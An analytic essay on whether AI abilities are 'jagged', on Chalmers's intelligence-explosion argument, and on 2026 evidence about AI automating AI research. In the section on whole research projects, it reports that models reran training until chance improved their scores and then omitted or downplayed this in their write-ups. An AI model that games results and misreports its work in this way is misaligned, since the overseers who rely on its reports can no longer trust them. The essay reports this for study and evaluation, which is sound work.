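The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss her view, which comes from the forthcoming paper "The Global Brain Argument". Schneider thinks chatbots are already like this, because they have some skills that far exceed any person's but struggle with tasks as basic as counting. To build a machine whose abilities matched an ordinary person's, engineers would have to make chatbots worse at some things and better at others, and they seem to have little reason to do that. She concludes that human-like AGI need not come before superintelligence, so people who expect to see it first might be caught off guard.

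Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree and go a little further. They deny that intelligence has a single scale with a well-defined top or human level. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think that any way of listing and weighing the possible goals and environments is partly arbitrary. One set of weights might give a machine a score of 3.56, while another, about equally sensible, might give a very different score. If there were a single scale, a machine on its way to superintelligence would have to pass through an overall human level, just as everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, whichever path they take. Even then, the machine might have a mixture of abilities that no person has.

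They call AI "strange intelligence" because it makes errors that few people would make, even in fields where it excels. An image classifier that recognises a huge range of objects may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence that a machine is unintelligent overall. High IQ scores are also weak evidence of a machine's overall intelligence, because they may not correlate with other abilities in machines as they do in people.

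Chilson and Schwitzgebel think savant-like machines are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines built so differently from brains will probably keep some weaknesses. This prediction is less secure than the rest of their argument. The difference in design explains why the weaknesses exist, but they may not last, because companies pay to find and fix them. Newer models, for example, are much better at counting than the chatbots Schneider had in mind.

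### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence doesn't exist, or isn't a single thing, and restated his argument without relying on the concept. The new version uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. H is a capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons, and it increases with G. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G will explode, and so will H, unless something prevents it.

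In symbols, let $G(a)$ be how much of the capacity system $a$ has, and let $G'(a)$ be the highest $G$ of any system that $a$ could build. The argument requires that whenever one later system $a$ has more G than another system $b$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose G is programming ability, people have a G of 1, and the best machine programmer they can build has a G of 1.1. Because that machine is 1.1 times as good as its builders, the best programmer it can build must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could build, so its successor has a G of at least 1.21. The next has a G of at least 1.33, and the 49th machine in the series is more than 100 times as good at programming as people are. This argument again uses the proportionality thesis, but applies it to an ability that people can test by running the programs.

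H could be, for example, the ability to diagnose rare diseases. Chalmers requires only that H "loosely tracks" G, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The table shows four ways H and G could be related. People are at 1 on both scales, and each machine is 10 percent better at programming than the last.

| How diagnosis depends on programming | H when G is 100 | G needed for H to reach 100 | Machines needed |
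|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: $H = G$ | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Square root: $H = \sqrt{G}$ | 10 | 10,000 | 97 |
| Logarithm: $H = 1 + \log_{10} G$ | 3 | $10^{99}$ | 2,392 |
| Ceiling: $H = 2 - 1/G$ | 1.99 | no amount is enough | never |

The first three rows meet Chalmers's condition, but in the third, meeting it has almost no practical value. Physical limits would end the series long before programming ability reached $10^{99}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the correlation were that weak and programming ability levelled off at 10,000 times the human level, the machines would be extraordinary programmers but only five times as good as people at diagnosis. Superintelligence would therefore follow soon only if H tracked G fairly closely, which is a stronger requirement than the one in Chalmers's proof.

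Chalmers replies to the worry about weak correlation that G doesn't have to raise H directly, as long as it raises the ability to create systems that have H. In his example, being good at design may not make a system happy, but it might help the system design happy ones. Similarly, a superb programmer that knew nothing about medicine might write an excellent diagnostic program. Chalmers adds that the correlations only have to hold for one type of system that people can build. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make the explosion interesting, but calls the extent of the correlation a "substantive open question".

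How well this reply works depends on why the correlation was weak. If diagnosis takes different skills from programming, a specialised program could supply them. If too few people have ever had the disease for anyone to learn much about it, a better programmer would lack the same data. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking hard, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet. This objection is better than the one about ladders, since it would apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure intelligence.

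### Whether machine abilities rise together

Researchers have looked for correlations among AI models' abilities with the method psychologists use to find g, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and reading comprehension. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A single general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent among people.

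Ilić and Gignac give reasons for caution. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. Many of the tests were also very long, which makes scores more reliable and so raises the correlations. Even among the six shortest tests, though, the average correlation was 0.63, well above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or something more like achievement, as when years of good schooling help a student do well in every subject.

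Other analyses have found much the same. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models that had not yet been trained as assistants. One component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three explained about 97 percent. Within each family of models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models. Among benchmarks tracked by the research group Epoch AI, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

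The most recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), examined 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard, four of them designed to resemble paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. A model's average on the other eleven tests accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in its score on one of these four. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81 percent, but under some statistical methods the average did better. So the models differ in more than one way, but a single number accounts for most of the difference.

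Part of this pattern comes from the models' release dates. Suppose two companies each release a model every year, and each model takes a mathematics test and a law test.

| Year | Company | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 35 | 25 |
| 2023 | B | 25 | 35 |
| 2024 | A | 55 | 45 |
| 2024 | B | 45 | 55 |
| 2025 | A | 75 | 65 |
| 2025 | B | 65 | 75 |

Each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. Yet across all six models, the correlation between scores on the two tests is +0.83, because both companies' models improve at both subjects every year.

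Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 AI models, and the general factor's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar correction, and the first factor's share of what the tests had in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. A strong general factor remained in both cases, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain why scores on different tests rise together. Models that do unusually well on one test for their release date tend to do well on others too.

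Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models specialise. It explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from early 2023 to early 2024, 80 percent over the following months, and 64 percent after companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, though the last figure comes from only four models. He also removed the general factor from five tests and found that what remained had an average correlation of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the five tests count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's remainders must sum to about zero, and pure noise would also produce an average correlation near −0.25. His finding that competition mathematics and advanced science are still correlated after the general factor is removed may be better evidence of specialised abilities.

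Correlations alone don't show why abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

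In Epoch AI's data, one component captured about half the variation. Models scored high on a second component, barely distinguishable from noise, if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fitted this pattern were all Anthropic's. The analyst took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Anthropic's models have since become very strong at mathematics, but that could have happened in either world.

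The difference matters a great deal for Chalmers's argument. In a deep world, machines that became better programmers would also become better at diagnosis without anyone working on it, and H would stay close to G. In a contingent world, each new ability would need its own data and training, so an explosion in programming ability would spread to other fields only as fast as people or machines could provide them. The real world is probably somewhere in between. Companies spend heavily on specialised training material, which would be odd if all abilities improved together without it, but the same basic kind of model can learn a very wide range of things.

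### Machines compared with people

These analyses compare models with one another, so they can't detect a weakness that every model shares. On Epoch AI's single scale of capability, for example, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but neither score shows what the model couldn't do. Comparing models with people one ability at a time gives a much more uneven picture.

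*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human abilities. An AI can score up to 10 points on each, and a total of 100 would be AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
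|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose in two years and none fell, as one would expect if abilities tend to rise together. But the gap between the best and worst abilities also grew, from 8 points to 10. The true gap may be wider, because no score can exceed 10, even for a system far better than an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged", and researchers now commonly use the word for AI that is superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others.

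The total also depends on the choice to add the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises this kind of average because strong abilities can hide weak ones. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, GPT-5 would get 0 out of 100 because its memory score is 0, and a single point for memory would lift it to about 49. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to this arbitrariness. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

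They also warn about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A company can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read with every request, but this is expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. Workarounds can still help a lot. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when software saved its reasoning between requests. But those puzzles are short, while an office worker has to remember what a client said months earlier.

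### Freelance jobs and unfamiliar games

The Remote Labor Index tests something closer to a job. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. AI agents receive freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as making an animated video or designing a building. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good. At first the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

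The scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a project with one serious flaw gets no credit. If every project had ten parts and an agent was equally likely to get each part right, a score of 2.5 percent would mean that it got 69 percent of the parts right, and a score of 41.3 percent would mean that it got 92 percent right. But all-or-nothing scoring is closer to how a client would judge the work, since a video that is nine-tenths finished is of little use.

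GPT-6 Astra, whose release led OpenAI's president to say that AGI had arrived, scores about 21 percent in Anthropic's table. This means it does worse than a professional on nearly four in five freelance projects. The professionals are specialists who each did the kind of work they do for a living, and one ordinary person who attempted all the projects would probably score close to zero. Astra is therefore well short of human level if that means a professional in every field, but probably beyond it if that means any one person.

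Video games can test AI against people who aren't specialists. According to NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, Togelius found that people still learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model, and closing that gap may be the truest test of human-level intelligence. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program trained on about 38 days of play for each game, while the professional tester it competed with had practised for about two hours.

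The September 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, supersede Togelius's finding for at least one kind of game. Astra, with its reasoning saved, needed fewer actions than the median human on most levels. But these games are turn-based. Many video games require quick reactions, a sense of three-dimensional space and a memory for places the player saw hours ago, which are close to the abilities on which GPT-5 scored worst. Success at turn-based puzzles doesn't show that a model would learn a new racing game as fast as a teenager.

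### When a machine reaches human level

A jagged system reaches human level in different abilities at different times. Suppose each of a machine's abilities, measured as a multiple of an ordinary person's, doubles every year. It matches people at mathematics in 2024 and at its weakest ability, say long-term memory, in 2030, when it is 64 times as good as people at mathematics. An observer who waits for it to match people at everything will announce human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence very soon afterwards. The observer may mistake this for an intelligence explosion, although the machine's abilities were improving at the same rate as before and some had been far beyond people's for years.

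Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can create a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack power grids and financial systems. Another is "recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without people and produce markedly better systems. If long-term memory or hearing did not matter much for that work, recursive AI could begin the process Good described while still worse than a child at some things.

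Weaknesses can also hold a system back for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose worst parts limit its power. A machine that forgot each day's work might be unable to run a two-year research project, however good it was at mathematics. But once engineers fixed that weakness, all its other abilities would become more useful at once. In the ten-part freelance projects, an agent that did nine parts perfectly but always failed the tenth would score zero, and fixing that one failure would raise its score to 100 percent. A jagged machine might therefore seem safely below human level for years and then pass it quickly.

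## Whether AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement

Recursive AI, which would do all AI research without people, could begin the process Good described. But the process might soon stall, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last or could need more chips than the AI's developer has. Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In 2010 he could support it only with a historical example. Researchers can now measure some of what AI contributes to AI research.

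### How close to proportional the gains must be

If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. But if the gains start at 10 percent and halve each time, the total gain never passes about 21 percent. Walsh similarly describes a system that improves each time by half the previous change, and so can improve forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence. He thinks most AI systems have followed this sort of pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty afterwards.

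Halving is a severe assumption, though. The table shows where the series ends if the first gain is 10 percent and later gains shrink more slowly.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Final intelligence (people = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | no limit |
| 98 percent | about 130 |
| 95 percent | about 7 |
| 50 percent | about 1.2 |

The thesis doesn't have to be exactly true for AI to reach a hundred times human intelligence. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is 98 percent as large as the one before, the 144th machine passes that mark. At 95 percent, no machine gets much beyond seven times human intelligence. The third gain would be 9.6 percent in the first case and 9.0 percent in the second, a difference probably too small for any existing test of AI to detect. We would therefore learn little about where self-improvement would end from watching its first few rounds.

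Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Turing and the computer. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still doubt that they would stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee greater design ability. Chalmers can restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the example supports it only if Turing's computers had some design ability, and it isn't obvious that they had any.

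Today's AI systems have some ability to do AI research, since they write code and run experiments for their successors. This makes it more plausible than it was that AI could speed up its own improvement, but the evidence is still early.

### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad's wider objection is that predicting an intelligence explosion means assuming that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. And fast growth often stops. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and gave an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth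 had a feedback mechanism too, since more people can have more children, so such a mechanism doesn't guarantee that growth will continue.

His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The slow fish near the surface get caught first, which leaves the clever ones near the bottom. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip designers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Walsh cites a related idea from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, that scientists need more and more specialised knowledge as they go deeper into a natural system such as the mind. Allen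 called this the "complexity brake".

The usual reply is that better AI, unlike a better drug, can do the research that leads to the next one. Thorstad answers that the difficulty lies in the problem itself and would slow artificial researchers too. He is right, but progress on a harder problem doesn't slow if research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as it did for chips.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process speeds up only tenfold. More generally, if AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor $k$, the overall speed-up is

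$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Mining, building factories and generating power all take time, and one slow step can delay the rest. This is a serious objection to predictions of superintelligence within days, but a tenfold speed-up would still turn a decade of research into a year.

Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and that circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. But a company can improve its software without making transistors smaller. Brains also show that physics allows human intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses.

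Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. He cites a review by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. This objection applies less well to weather forecasts, where gains are measured directly in days of warning. Chess programs also far surpassed the best humans through linear gains, so such gains may delay superintelligence without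 preventing it.

Thorstad argues against a very demanding claim. He grants that diminishing returns may not threaten research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Superintelligence in Chalmers's sense surely requires a larger advance than that, but a machine that clearly beats the best humans in most fields, which is closer to Bostrom's definition, might not.

### Returns to software research

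Bostrom models the speed of progress as the design effort that goes into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. He expects recalcitrance to be low for a while, partly because engineers could feed a system more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. He may underrate what a single mind could do with it, since no one person has read it all, but the question is hard to settle by listing examples. Economists take the more useful approach of estimating how fast effort and difficulty each grow.

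The number they need is the returns to software research, $r$. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research that anyone has done so far. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work on half the computing power, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run twice as many artificial researchers. If $S$ is efficiency and $R$ is cumulative research, and AI supplies all the research labour, then

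$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

where $k$ is a constant that sets the initial speed. Each doubling of $R$ takes twice as much research as the one before, because there is twice as much to add. But there are also $2^r$ times as many researchers to do it. The time each doubling takes is therefore $2/2^r$, or $2^{1-r}$, times the time the previous one took. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings speed up. If it is below 1, they slow down, although progress never stops.

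Suppose the first doubling of research takes a year.

| $r$ | Ten doublings of research take | Software efficiency has then risen | A thousandfold rise in efficiency takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 6 years | 4,096-fold | about 5 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 1,024-fold | about 10 years |
| 0.7 | about 30 years | 128-fold | about 79 years |

A modestly higher $r$ therefore means something like an explosion instead of long, slow growth. When $r$ is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must fail at some point, presumably as software approaches the best that is possible.

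Thorstad's chip example helps show what $r$ measures. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative research grew at the same rate as yearly research, $r$ was about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, yet returns were still far above the threshold. Chip progress didn't explode, because chips weren't doing the research and new chips also need factories.

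The best-known estimates for AI software come from the research organisation Forethought. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6 at the point when AI takes over AI research, with a middle estimate of 1.2. It gives full automation about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. The middle value favours acceleration, but too weakly to rely on, because the estimates are partly judgements and the range for $r$ runs from a marked slowdown to extreme acceleration.

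### Whether computing power holds research back

The calculation above assumes that research needs only researchers, but it also needs chips, because people test ideas about AI by training models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than the final training of models it released. A million artificial researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

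How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose research output $Q$ depends equally on computing power $C$ and labour $L$:

$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If AI raises labour a thousandfold and the company gets no more chips, output changes as follows.

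| $\sigma$ | Research output rises |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 330-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
| 0.5 | about twofold |
| 0 | not at all |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean researchers could get round a shortage of chips quite easily. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the most advanced models of the day, gave about zero. On that assumption, a company with ten times as many chips can run no more experiments than before if its models also take ten times as much computing power to train.

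The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and there isn't enough data to show which is right. The data cover only four companies over ten years, and staff and chips usually increased together, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) calls for direct experiments for this reason. Researchers most need to know whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. If it usually does, a clever researcher can learn a lot with little computing power.

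In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. So a company can make a lot of progress through software. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The experiments that produce better algorithms may themselves need a great many chips, in which case software progress would still depend on hardware.

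### What the companies measured in 2026

Tests of AI models are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing published research results, on which AI scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But it points out that such tests can't show the effect on AI development. Measuring that effect requires looking inside the companies that develop AI.

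OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how long AI agents ran inside the company. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the company's researchers. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. An hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, so OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had stepped in at least once. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

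OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate understates the improvement if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, but overstates it if they have learned which jobs agents are good at.

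In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured this share. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely by itself.

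A company's own model is not an ideal judge of how much that model contributes. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't directly measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it does.

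Staff surveys are even less reliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. In February 2026, METR reported new data suggesting that newer models do speed programmers up. But in May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

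METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear measure of success, and it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

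### From faster work to faster progress

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Someone who spends half her time coding and half deciding what to code could then at most double her output, even if coding took no time. In practice, she might use the faster coding to try more ideas and spend less time choosing among them, which would help somewhat.

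Experts differ widely on how much a gain in labour productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take productivity gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, rejects this and guesses that making labour about five times as fast would be enough. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eight. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, staff who worked four times as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, 1.6 times on the AI Futures figure and 1.3 times on Anthropic's, taking the gain Anthropic described to be fortyfold. All three imply a real acceleration, but much less than fourfold.

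### Whole research projects

To do research without people, AI also has to choose what to investigate and recognise when an approach has failed. Two studies in 2026 tested this, and the AI did poorly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by Epoch AI that asked models to invent a new training technique. The standard was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

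Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for the much slower training it caused. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier ones. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using such systems would need people to check every result, which would cancel some of the time saved.

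Newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. This suggests that the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

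In a more open-ended test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, one question to each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

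The two agents understood the questions and proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers, but dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

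The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. These models are already several months old. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

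AI can solve the Navier–Stokes problem and still fail to write an acceptable conference paper because a computer can check a proof, but there is no quick way to check whether a research question is worth another week. If humans still have to make this kind of judgement, it will limit how much automation can speed up research, however fast the engineering becomes. But the agents' mistakes don't look permanent, since training could plausibly stop them from giving up too early and leaving the budget unspent.

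### Whether the pace is already rising

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

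METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone was adding about 0.7 times the old pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These conclusions are tentative. Different analyses of the scores gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including other companies' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly involved tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team reached the 80 percent figure.

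Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI agents were doing very little research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which people invented. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how well straight lines and accelerating curves predicted results they had not yet been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and reasoning models again seemed to be the cause. A one-off discovery can speed up progress for a year or two without making the next discovery easier.

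Even if AI did cause an acceleration, that wouldn't show that $r$ is above 1. Suppose AI does its share of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. As AI's share rises from 50 percent to 75 and then 90, research becomes two, four and ten times as fast as with people alone. Research keeps accelerating throughout this period even if $r$ is only 0.7. The slowdown comes only when AI does all the research and has no more human work to take over. The 2026 measurements all come from before that point, so they are good evidence that AI is making research faster but almost no evidence about whether the gains would sustain themselves without people.

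To find out whether AI speeds up its own improvement, researchers would need to hold computing power fixed, let AI do nearly all the research, and see whether each improvement came sooner than the last. No company has published such a test, and running one at full scale would mean starting the process that researchers want to be warned about. A smaller test, such as letting AI agents improve a small model over many rounds, might be safer, but the results might not carry over to large models.

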